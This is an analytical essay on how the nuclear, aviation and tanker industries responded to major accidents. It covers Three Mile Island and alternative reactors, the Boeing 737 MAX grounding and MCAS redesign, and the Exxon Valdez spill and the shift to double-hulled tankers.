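The changes probably made accidents less likely as well. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a 1983 study by Doan Phung, who estimated that they had cut the probability of an accident by a factor of six in pressurized-water reactors and three in boiling-water reactors, the other main kind of light-water reactor. Phung attributed most of the gain to more reliable feedwater systems and to procedures and inspections that reduced human error. Such estimates are uncertain, because analysts have to assume a probability for each component failure and their results vary widely.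 But Phung was hardly a defender of the old design, since he worked at the Institute for Energy Analysis in Oak Ridge, whose director, Alvin Weinberg, wanted the country to develop a new kind of reactor.

Adding equipment to finished plants was expensive and sometimes of doubtful benefit. New parts could interact with old ones in unforeseen ways. Plant operators complained, for example, that the braces the NRC required to protect pipes from earthquakes held the pipes too rigidly to expand when hot, and some critics thought this made the pipes more likely to fail. Replacing worn-out steam generators, a repair unrelated to the accident, shows how much major reactor work could cost at the time. It came to $60 million to $80 million per plant, and the utility also had to buy electricity elsewhere while the plant was down.

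### Whether the accident caused the retreat

After the accident, utilities made safety fixes to existing reactors and pulled back from building new ones, but the pullback had started earlier. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, and they had canceled several dozen earlier orders by the time of the accident. The Office of Technology Assessment found that every plant in operation or under active construction in 1984 had been ordered by the end of 1974.

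Most of the explanation is financial. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, and in 1982 it fell. Reactors also cost far more than their buyers had expected, partly because utilities had committed to large plants before anyone had finished one. In Washington State, a group of public utilities invested $2.1 billion in a reactor, then suspended work on it when it was 60% complete.

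The accident probably deepened and prolonged the retreat, because it brought new regulations and more public opposition, both of which could delay plants under construction and raise their cost. It is hard to say by how much, because many of the projects that utilities canceled after 1979 were already in trouble. The accident alone does not seem to have been decisive, since France used pressurized-water reactors based on an American design and kept building them through the 1980s. France had a state-owned utility and a government determined to reduce the country's dependence on oil.

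American utilities also kept running their existing reactors and finished many of those under construction, so the number in operation rose through the 1980s. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island eventually returned to service and ran until 2019.

The lack of orders hurt the alternatives more than it hurt the light-water reactor. Manufacturers of light-water reactors could earn money by servicing existing plants, but a new design needed a first buyer. Congress was unlikely to force a change of design, given the entrenched dispute over nuclear power that Birkland described.

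### The reactors that promised inherent safety

Weinberg and others wanted reactors that would stay safe through physical processes such as gravity and convection, even if pumps failed and operators made mistakes. Light-water reactors gave operators little time to respond to a failure. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the core of a pressurized-water reactor could begin to melt after 40 minutes if certain important safety components failed.

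The high-temperature gas-cooled reactor uses helium to carry away heat and graphite to slow the neutrons. Graphite can absorb a lot of heat, so the temperature rises slowly if cooling stops, and operators have about ten hours before the fuel fails. Designers of a smaller, modular version hoped to do without emergency cooling, because a small core could shed its leftover heat without pumps.

The Swedish company ASEA-Atom went further with a design it called PIUS, for Process Inherent Ultimately Safe. It put the core at the bottom of a deep pool of water containing boron, inside a concrete vessel 35 meters high. An open duct connects the pool to the water circulating through the core, but in normal operation the hot circulating water and the cold pool water stay apart because their densities differ. If the core gets hot enough to produce steam, the balance of pressure fails and pool water flows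 up into the core. The boron then absorbs neutrons and stops the chain reaction, and the pool keeps the core covered for about a week. None of this requires an operator to act, so in principle the fuel would not melt even if the crew misread every instrument, as the crew at Three Mile Island nearly did.

In 1984 PIUS was still a concept. ASEA-Atom had run computer simulations, and the Tennessee Valley Authority had run a small test of the flow patterns. Engineers did not know whether the boundary between hot and cold water would remain stable. If it didn't, ordinary fluctuations might let in the pool water and shut down the plant unnecessarily. Maintenance also looked difficult, because the pumps and steam generators would be underwater and workers would have to replace fuel from 80 feet away.

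The integral fast reactor, which Argonne National Laboratory developed from 1984, used liquid sodium as its coolant. In April 1986, engineers at Argonne's test reactor in Idaho disabled the automatic shutdown system at full power, then turned off the coolant pumps. The core expanded as it heated, which let more neutrons escape, and the chain reaction died down without damage. But the project also involved recycling plutonium, which worried people who wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Congress ended the program in 1994 at the Clinton administration's request.

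Canada's heavy-water reactor was much further along in development than any of these. It uses water made with a heavier form of hydrogen, and a separate tank of this water can help cool the fuel if the main cooling fails. Canada had already built a commercial fleet that worked very well. In 1982, heavy-water reactors worldwide ran at an average of 71% of capacity, compared with 59% for pressurized-water reactors and 60% for boiling-water reactors.

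The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless thought American utilities were unlikely to adopt the heavy-water reactor. No American company sold one, and no American utility had run one. The NRC would have had to adapt its licensing procedures, which could have led to design changes of unknown cost. The heavy water accounted for about 20% of the construction cost, so the plants would probably have been no cheaper to build, although their fuel would have cost less. So even though the heavy-water reactor was a finished product with a better operating record, its advantages had to be large enough for a utility to accept several years of uncertainty to get it.

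The same report ranked the alternatives by several standards, and the order changed with the standard. PIUS and the modular gas-cooled reactor did best on safety. Improved light-water reactors came first on how well engineers could predict their performance, and that ranking almost reversed the safety order. The report found nothing "dramatically better" than improved light-water designs and described "a large inertia" against leaving a technology in which the industry had invested so much time. It still favored research on the alternatives. According to the report, the government would have to pay for that research because the reactor manufacturers did not see a big enough market.

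Weinberg and his colleagues were more hopeful in *The Second Nuclear Era* (1985), but they too described a research program rather than a product. They found that existing reactors had become much safer since the accident and that PIUS and the modular gas-cooled reactor showed considerable promise. They recommended public and private funding for design work and, if that went well, a large prototype. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear Power Options Viability Study*, which began in 1984, considered reactors for the years 2000 to 2010. It found the new concepts potentially viable in that period, but there was too little information to tell whether they could compete on cost.

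Supporters of the safer designs were asking for about two decades of development, but the accident had drawn attention to those designs for perhaps two years.

### How Fort St. Vrain performed

The United States already had one gas-cooled reactor generating electricity, the 330-megawatt Fort St. Vrain plant north of Denver. It began as a demonstration project in 1965, first produced power in 1976, and entered commercial operation in July 1979, four months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The timing offered an unusual chance to show that an alternative to the light-water reactor could work.

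Its safety features worked. Helium stopped flowing through the core 17 times in seven years, once for 23 minutes, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported no damage to the core or any other component. Workers there also received the lowest radiation exposures in the industry.

But the plant was often out of service. According to Wald, its capacity factor was 14%. The machines that circulated the helium had bearings lubricated with water, which leaked into the reactor and corroded some of the parts. *USA: Fort St. Vrain nuclear operations to end*, a notice in NUEXCO's monthly report to the nuclear industry, attributes almost half of the plant's downtime to this moisture. The owner shut the reactor down permanently in August 1989 and later converted the site to natural gas. Modern Power Systems notes that the reactor had achieved some of its best results just before the shutdown.

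Fort St. Vrain was the only plant of its kind in the country, so its faults counted against the whole design. A supporter of gas-cooled reactors could reasonably argue that the bearing problem had nothing to do with helium cooling as such, and that a second plant could have used different bearings. Light-water reactors had also suffered from leaks, cracks and corrosion, but their owners had been able to learn from dozens of plants. A utility comparing the two designs in the 1980s would have had to weigh the chance that a light-water reactor might someday have a serious accident against the likelihood that a plant like Fort St. Vrain would be out of service on any given day.

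### Lock-in and the case against it

The best-known explanation of the light-water reactor's success comes from the economist Robin Cowan. His *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-In* (1990) argues that the design won because of an early lead that had little to do with whether it was the best way to generate electricity. The US Navy chose pressurized water for its submarines, where a compact reactor was valuable. When the government wanted a civilian nuclear plant quickly in the 1950s, the naval design was the furthest along.

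Government support and below-cost sales then extended the light-water reactor's lead. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the Second World War, and that power reactors made up around 40% of the commission's research on average. The government also limited the industry's liability for accidents. General Electric and Westinghouse sold early plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, and utilities ordered many more before they had much experience running them.

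A simple example shows how such a lead can sustain itself. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100, the first plant of a rival design costs 90, and each design gets 10% cheaper whenever the number of plants built doubles. After 64 light-water plants (six doublings), the next one costs 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 53. The rival would cost about 48 with the same experience, but nobody has built one, so the first still costs 90. Each utility sensibly chooses the light-water plant, even though the country would have been better off building the rival from the start.

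In this example, an accident changes the next buyer's choice only if the required repairs add more than 37 to the cost of the light-water plant. Otherwise, the repaired light-water plant is still cheaper than its rival. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why proof that a rival is safer may not be enough to displace an established design.

Cowan's account has been influential. An article in Nuclear Engineering International calls his study a landmark and agrees that factors outside the technology largely drove the choice of reactor. It notes that gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* goes further and argues that dependence on the light-water reactor kept engineers from developing a safer one even after severe accidents. This is too strong, since engineers in Sweden, Germany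 and the United States did develop safer concepts but lacked customers for them.

Other researchers doubt that the rivals were as good as the lock-in story implies. The physicist M. V. Ramana reviewed the American and German gas-cooled reactors in *The checkered operational history of high-temperature gas-cooled reactors* (2016) and concluded that their performance gave reasons to reject the technology. Sodium-cooled breeder reactors were meant to save uranium, which their supporters worried the world would run out of, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). In 1970 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that plutonium would be a predominant source of energy by 2000. But uranium remained plentiful, so utilities had little reason to pay for a reactor that saved it.

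Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, prominent critics of lock-in theories, argue that an early lead is an economic failure only if people could have known about a better option and switching to it would have been worth the cost. Nobody could show in 1984 that PIUS met this standard. The assumption that experience makes plants cheaper is also questionable, because US construction costs rose as utilities built more reactors. Experience seems to have helped more with running the plants than with building them.

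Lock-in still explains much of what happened after 1979. Utilities, regulators and suppliers knew how to work with light-water reactors, so repairing the design was easier to approve and carry out than replacing it. But this does not mean the country missed a better reactor. The heavy-water reactor is the strongest evidence for Cowan's side, because it had a good record and still couldn't enter the American market. Fort St. Vrain is much weaker evidence, because a utility could reject it on its record alone.

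### Passive safety inside the light-water reactor

Some of the ideas behind the alternatives survived in new light-water reactors. In a survey before the 1984 report, utilities said they wanted simpler plants that responded more slowly to faults, with passive safety features wherever possible. They wanted many of the same qualities as Weinberg, but in the kind of reactor they already owned.

Manufacturers responded with designs such as Westinghouse's AP600 and General Electric's simplified boiling-water reactor. These store large volumes of water above the core. In an emergency, a few reliable valves open and the water drains by gravity, so the plant does not need large pumps or a large power supply to keep the core covered. The National Academies describe these systems as semi-passive and suggest they could avoid some of the extra cost of a purely passive design such as PIUS. In *Nuclear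 Power* (1992), the National Academies assessed both reactors alongside PIUS, the modular gas-cooled reactor and the sodium-cooled PRISM. By then, utilities could get passive safety in a light-water design.

No one bought the AP600, but Westinghouse enlarged it into the AP1000, which can cool itself for 72 hours without operators or outside power. China started its first AP1000s in 2018, and two more entered service at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. The Georgia project finished about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, so passive safety did not solve the financial problems that had stopped orders in the 1970s.

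### The Soviet RBMK after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is a useful comparison because it was far worse than Three Mile Island and the reactor's design was clearly a major cause. The RBMK reactor there used graphite to slow neutrons and water to remove heat. The chain reaction could speed up when the water boiled away, and inserting the control rods could briefly speed it up further because of their graphite tips. The GAO compared the RBMK with Fort St. Vrain and found that Fort St. Vrain's fuel gave operators hours to avoid a major accident, while Chernobyl's allowed only seconds. International experts at first put most of the blame on the operators, then shifted more of it to the design in 1992. The Soviet Union still kept its other RBMKs, modifying them with more highly enriched fuel, additional neutron absorbers and faster, redesigned control rods. Ukraine closed the last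 reactor at Chernobyl in 2000 under an agreement with Western governments, and Lithuania closed its two RBMKs in 2004 and 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union. Russia kept several running into the 2020s and has been replacing them with pressurized-water reactors as they reach the end of their lives. This replacement has taken decades, and Soviet industry was already building pressurized-water reactors before the disaster.

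### Non-light-water reactors in 2026

Other kinds of reactor are attracting serious investment again. China's Shidao Bay plant, which uses two modular gas-cooled reactors, entered commercial operation in December 2023. When engineers cut off the active cooling in tests, the reactors cooled down naturally, as designers of the modular reactor had predicted in the 1980s. Russia has operated sodium-cooled reactors for decades. In the United States, TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming that it hopes to finish around 2030, X-energy is developing a reactor cooled by helium, and Kairos Power is developing one cooled by molten salt.

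This revival began because governments want electricity generated without emitting carbon dioxide and technology companies need power for data centers, not because of a recent accident. In October 2024, Google agreed to buy electricity from future Kairos reactors, and Amazon invested in X-energy. Both companies committed money before the first plant existed, which no buyer ever did for PIUS. Fuel is still an obstacle, because several of the designs need uranium enriched to a level that few suppliers outside Russia can provide.

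The same demand is helping the incumbent light-water reactor. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is preparing to restart. Ontario, whose existing nuclear plants all use heavy water, has chosen a light-water design for the small reactors it is adding at Darlington. That design, the BWRX-300, descends from General Electric's simplified boiling-water reactor and cools its core by natural circulation.

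## The Boeing 737 MAX grounding

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Aviation authorities then grounded the aircraft worldwide. The American ban lasted 20 months, the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history (Levin, *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, 2020). Airlines had to do without the MAX completely, whereas most light-water reactors had kept running after Three Mile Island. Boeing nevertheless repaired the aircraft and kept selling it, and in 2026 it was starting up an additional assembly line for it.

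### New engines on an old airframe

The 737 dates from 1967, and starting in 2005 Boeing studied a completely new aircraft to replace it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what happened to that plan. In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's only large rival, launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. He thought the right answer was probably a new small airplane toward the end of the decade.

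American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In the spring of 2011, its chief executive told Boeing's chief executive that the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. One industry analyst estimated that a new design would cost Boeing about $10 billion, while fitting new engines to the 737 would cost about $3 billion. Boeing chose the new engines. That July, American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus but also promised to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with the new engines. By the end of August, five airlines had committed to buying 496 of the re-engined 737s, which became the MAX.

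The 737 sits low to the ground, and the new engines were too large to hang where the old ones had. Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, sets a minimum for how hard a pilot must pull on the control column in such conditions. According to the FAA's summary of the MAX review (2020), the column felt too light near a stall and in some tight maneuvers. Passenger flights rarely encounter either situation, but the MAX still had to meet the rule.

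Boeing solved the problem with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It used the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle became too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, which pushed the nose down and made the column feel heavier.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if such training proved necessary. A prominent new flight-control system could have led regulators to require the training, and Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed.

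### One sensor and a repeating command

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS relied on only one. On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Bali installed a secondhand left sensor that was wrong by about 21 degrees because of an earlier faulty repair. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. The crew landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

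The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air Flight 610, and the crew found themselves in a loop:

1. The left sensor indicated that the nose was much too high.
2. MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, a full command took a little over nine seconds.
3. The pilot pressed a switch on the control wheel to move the stabilizer back.
4. When he released the switch, MCAS reset. Five seconds later it started again, because the sensor reading was still high.

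Each MCAS command started from the stabilizer's current position. If MCAS added 2.5 degrees and the pilot removed only 1.5, the aircraft was one degree further out of balance after every round. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. A message that the two sensors disagreed would have been more useful, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. An Indonesian diver later died during the recovery.

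On November 7 the FAA ordered pilots to use a revised version of an existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer. The agency reasoned that an average crew could work out the problem because the crew on the previous flight had done so. That was weak evidence, since the previous crew had needed a third pilot's help. An FAA analysis the following month estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

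On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. This crew did cut power to the stabilizer's motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer back by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13.

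### Pilots, software, regulators or the airframe

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said in April 2019 that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Some evidence supports this view. The Ethiopian crew left the engines at takeoff power, which made the stabilizer harder to turn by hand. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their final report of December 2022, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) replied that the crew could still have recovered by following the procedures.

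However, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will react within four seconds. Dan Carey, then head of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that the claim about US-trained pilots was "presumptuous and not supported by fact".

Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, the miscalibration of that sensor, an incomplete log entry and the crew's handling of the emergency. Each had its own remedy, and none of the remedies required Boeing to stop making the aircraft.

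Boeing and the FAA concentrated on the software, where the fault was easy to identify. A Boeing engineer had questioned MCAS's reliance on one sensor in 2015, and others raised concerns in 2016 about it activating repeatedly. Boeing had also built a two-sensor version of MCAS for a military tanker, so it knew how to make a safer one.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, reviewed how the FAA had certified the MAX. American rules allow a manufacturer to certify a modified aircraft as an amendment to an earlier design. The panel found that the FAA had followed this process, which worked for separate changes but did not adequately account for their combined effects or how pilots would respond to them. The House committee's staff criticized the FAA more harshly, finding that Boeing employees who did certification work on the agency's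 behalf had failed to pass on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

Experts disagreed about whether the amendment process was to blame. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts whether certifying the MAX as a new type would have made it safer, and they said it would not. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because the MAX did not have to meet many safety rules written since 1967.

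Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, traced the crashes back to the decision "to update a half-century-old design". Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, whose grandniece died in the Ethiopian crash, said the MAX should never fly again. Only their account implied that the aircraft should be replaced. The strongest version is that the new engines made the airframe unsafe and the MCAS software hid the problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency tested this and reported in January 2021 that the MAX was stable and had no tendency to pitch up even without MCAS.

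A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. The old airframe created a problem that a new design could have avoided, and Boeing had a reason to conceal its solution because it wanted to keep pilot training the same. But this does not show that the MAX could not be fixed.

### What Boeing changed

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Used one | Compares two and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
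| Activation | Could repeat five seconds after the pilot released the switch | Acts once, then cannot act again until the angle of attack has dropped |
| Limit | Up to 2.5 degrees per command, with no limit on the total | Up to 2.5 degrees per event, with a cap on the total |
| Sensor disagreement alert | Worked only with an optional gauge | Standard on every MAX |

The 21-degree error on the Lion Air flight was almost four times the new threshold, so the revised software would have turned MCAS off. As a further safeguard, the cap on total movement stops MCAS while the pilot can still keep the aircraft level using the control column alone.

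When the sensors roughly agree, the software takes the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous result. If the last result was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 3.2 and 6, it uses 3.2, so one unsteady sensor has little effect. MCAS can still operate on a single sensor if the computer detects an electrical failure in the other. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS could then give only one command.

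The review also led to fixes for faults that had not caused either crash. The aircraft's two flight-control computers now check each other's stabilizer commands and can block a wrong one. Boeing rerouted wiring in 12 areas to keep a short circuit from moving the stabilizer. The MAX had not complied with a 2007 rule that required these wires to be separated. Boeing also added or revised eight emergency checklists. In January 2020 it dropped its opposition to simulator training, which then became part of the special course that US airline pilots had to complete before flying the MAX.

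The MAX had to keep MCAS because, according to the FAA, the aircraft would not meet the handling rules without it and Boeing had not proposed a comparable system. The agency lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020, after its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, said he was completely confident in the aircraft. Flying magazine reported that victims' families and Nader still criticized the review and the FAA's close ties to Boeing.

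### The deadline for a modern alerting system

A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and gave the agency more control over company employees who did certification work. It also set a deadline for a specific cockpit change.

Most modern airliners have a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 was the only airliner in Boeing's current range without one. In a 2012 presentation quoted by the House committee, Boeing staff warned that meeting the latest alerting rule would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and require more pilot training. The FAA granted an exception, citing cost and practicality. Some experts think a modern system could have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

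The 2020 act barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without a compliant alerting system after December 27, 2022. The deadline did not affect the MAX versions already in service, but Boeing was still trying to certify the small 737-7 and the large 737-10. In 2022 its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said the company might cancel the 737-10 if Congress did not help. Boeing also argued that pilots would be safer with the same alerts in every 737 they flew.

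Congress lifted the deadline in December 2022 but attached conditions. The 737-10 would get a synthetic angle-of-attack system, which further checks the two physical sensors, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. In a notice about the law, the FAA (2025) set out how the rest of the fleet would get both features. Airlines must retrofit existing MAXs within three years of the 737-10's certification, at Boeing's expense, according to CAPA, an aviation research firm.

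For passengers on existing aircraft, the compromise was probably better than the rule it replaced. Congress gave up the more ambitious change once it threatened a product that airlines had ordered. But the original deadline would have done nothing for the hundreds of MAXs already flying, while the retrofit reaches all of them. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes fewer false readings and a much simpler checklist when a sensor fails.

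### Why airlines did not switch

Airlines that lost confidence in the MAX had one realistic alternative, the Airbus A320 family. The manufacturers' delivery figures, which include older versions of both aircraft, show that Airbus could do little to make up the shortfall.

| Year | Boeing 737s delivered | Airbus A320 family delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 580 | 626 |
| 2019 | 127 | 642 |
| 2020 | 43 | 446 |
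| 2023 | 396 | 571 |
| 2025 | 447 | 607 |

In 2019 Boeing delivered 453 fewer 737s than the year before, and Airbus delivered only 16 more aircraft from the A320 family. Airbus already had thousands of unfilled orders, so a new customer had to wait years. The pandemic then cut air travel in 2020, which made it easier for airlines to wait for the MAX.

Switching to Airbus would not have given airlines a new kind of aircraft either. The A320neo was also an older twin-engine design with new engines. It relies more on computers than the 737 does, since its computers interpret the pilot's commands before moving the control surfaces. Customers therefore had a reason to choose Airbus if they thought Boeing was careless, but not if they objected to re-engining old designs or to automated flight controls.

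Pilot training was another obstacle. Pilots need a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each type of aircraft, and all versions of the 737 share one. Southwest flies only 737s and can assign any of its pilots to any of them. If it had bought A320s, it would have had to retrain pilots and mechanics and stock a second set of spare parts.

Boeing could not have offered a new design in time. Even the re-engined 737 took almost six years from its launch in 2011 to its first passenger flight in 2017. The 787, a new design, took more than seven. The 777X, a large jet based on the older 777, was launched in 2013 and was still waiting for certification in August 2026, according to Quartz (2026). A successor to the 737 started on the day of the grounding would probably not have carried passengers before 2026. The repaired MAX was ready in 20 months. Boeing had also already built 450 MAXs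 that it had not yet delivered, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020).

By January 2020, Boeing had estimated that the crashes would cost it nearly $19 billion. That was almost twice the analyst's 2011 estimate for a new aircraft, so re-engining turned out to be the more expensive choice. The expense also left Boeing with less money to develop a replacement and more need for the income from the MAX.

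Orders for the MAX recovered after the grounding. The parent company of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 aircraft in June 2019, during the grounding, but customers canceled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020. Boeing had about 4,600 unfilled MAX orders just before the grounding. In October 2026, it had 1,555 orders for the 737-10. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) puts that at more than 30% of the outstanding total, which implies a backlog of up to about 5,200 aircraft, or roughly nine years of production at 47 a month.

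### The remaining variants and a possible successor

The FAA certified the 737-7 on August 3, 2026. The FAA (2026) said the process took almost a decade and that its own staff did or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, human factors and alerting. In July, the agency had also let Boeing resume certifying each finished MAX as safe to fly, a power it took away in 2019.

The 737-10 followed on October 20. According to Ryan, it was the first commercial aircraft to meet the full requirements of the 2020 act. Its approval set the deadlines for the new alerting features. Newly built MAXs must have them from October 2027, and older ones must be retrofitted by October 2029. Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expected the first deliveries in 2027. Boeing plans to build the 737-10 on the additional line in Everett, Washington, but Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing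 clears key regulatory hurdle*, reported in November that it still had to pass an FAA audit before deliveries could begin.

Boeing has begun early work on a possible new jet. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in July that the company first had to improve its finances, technology and deliveries (Compton, *New Boeing aircraft development hampered by backlog of existing orders, says CEO*, 2026). He expected Boeing to have enough money to launch a successor to the MAX by the end of the decade, but warned that demand might be the bigger constraint (The Irish Times, *Boeing says it will be ready to fund new plane programme*, 2026). By September Boeing had named an executive to plan how it would manufacture its next aircraft (Ostrower and Johnsson, *Boeing's former Wichita chief to play a critical role*). A successor may well arrive in the 2030s, but the crashes will not be the reason for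 it.

### How well the repair has worked

The crashes of 2018 and 2019 are still the MAX's only fatal accidents. This is strong evidence that the repair worked, because the earlier rate was so high, at three or four fatal crashes per million flights by outside estimates. If 1,500 MAXs, fewer than are now in service, each fly four times a day, they make about 2.2 million flights a year. At the old rate, they would have roughly seven to nine fatal crashes a year.

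A rate based on two crashes is very uncertain, and the software is not the only reason for the improvement. Pilots now know that MCAS exists and have practiced dealing with its failure. But even if the true rate before the grounding had been a tenth of the estimate, several years without a fatal crash would still be encouraging.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had opened the panel during a factory repair and failed to reinstall four bolts. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft for about three weeks and limited MAX production to 38 a month. It raised the limit in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*).

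The accident had nothing to do with MCAS or the position of the engines, although critics saw it as proof that the MAX was still unsafe. The same workers could have left the bolts out of a completely new aircraft. The accident is better evidence for the House staff's complaint that Boeing put production schedules ahead of safety, a problem that neither new flight-control software nor a new airframe from the same factory could fix.

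## The Exxon Valdez spill and the switch to double-hulled tankers

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska. The captain had left the bridge, and the officer in charge turned too late. The reef tore open eight of the ship's eleven cargo tanks. MarineLink's *31 Years Ago Today* (2020) puts the spill at about 258,000 of the 1.26 million barrels on board (11 million gallons). The ship had a single hull, like most tankers at the time. Congress responded with a law that phased out single-hulled tankers in American waters, and other countries followed. Single-hulled tankers had almost disappeared from international trade about 25 years after the spill, whereas light-water reactors and the 737 MAX stayed in use after their accidents.

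### What a second hull does

On a single-hulled tanker, one layer of steel separates the oil from the sea. Shipbuilders had used this arrangement since 1886. A double-hulled tanker has a second layer inside the first, usually about two meters in. The space between them stays empty while the ship is loaded with oil, and the crew fills it with seawater on the return trip to keep the ship stable. If a rock or another ship pierces only the outer layer, water enters the gap and the oil stays in its tank. Some tankers have only a double bottom, which helps in groundings, or only double sides, which help in collisions.

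A hole in the bottom of a single-hulled tanker releases only part of the oil, because the seawater outside presses inward. Suppose the oil in a tank is 20 meters deep and the sea outside reaches 16 meters above the ship's bottom. A cubic meter of this oil weighs 0.88 tons and a cubic meter of seawater 1.025 tons. At the hole, the oil presses outward with 20 × 0.88 = 17.6 tons per square meter, and the sea presses inward with 16 × 1.025 = 16.4. Oil flows out until the two pressures match, at an oil depth of 16.4 / 0.88, or about 18.6 meters. By then the tank has lost about 7% of its oil, and waves, currents and a falling tide can wash out more.

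A second hull prevents spills in minor groundings and low-speed collisions. It does less when a rock or a ship's bow cuts through both hulls, and it may do nothing for a tanker that explodes or breaks up in a storm. Arthur McKenzie, the director of the Tanker Advisory Center in New York, supported double hulls. But his center found that half of all spilled oil came from loaded tankers that sank after an explosion, a fire or bad weather, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Double Hulls, Officer Training Key Tanker Safety Issues*. Nobody had enough information to tell whether double hulls would have kept those ships afloat.

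### Double hulls before the spill

The United States had tried to get double bottoms adopted internationally in the 1970s. The United Nations agency for shipping, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), held conferences on tanker pollution in 1973 and 1978. Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament, lists double bottoms for all new tankers among the proposals for the 1978 conference. But shipowners and most other maritime nations objected to the cost and doubted the benefit.

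The conferences paid more attention to the oil that tankers discharged in normal operation, which was a larger source of pollution than accidents. Crews used to pump seawater into dirty cargo tanks as ballast and later empty it into the sea. The new rules required new ships to have separate ballast tanks, and the 1978 conference also required builders to place some of these tanks where they would shield part of the hull.

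This compromise could make spills from groundings worse. A ship with separate ballast tanks needs a taller hull to carry the same cargo, so the oil stands higher above the waterline and pushes harder through a hole in the bottom. The National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991) cites a Coast Guard estimate that many of these designs increased the expected loss of oil in groundings, by up to 90%. The Exxon Valdez was little more than two years old when it hit the reef, and Burman's *Marine Oil Spills* (1993) describes it as state-of-the-art.

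Oil companies also argued that double bottoms could be dangerous. A flooded double bottom makes a ship sit more firmly on the rocks, and the companies said this could make it capsize or hinder salvage. A 1990 document from the Alaska Legislature reports that the Coast Guard and the Office of Technology Assessment had studied actual groundings and found that a firm grounding instead helped salvage crews. The Coast Guard also believed that the Exxon Valdez would have sunk if it had come off the reef.

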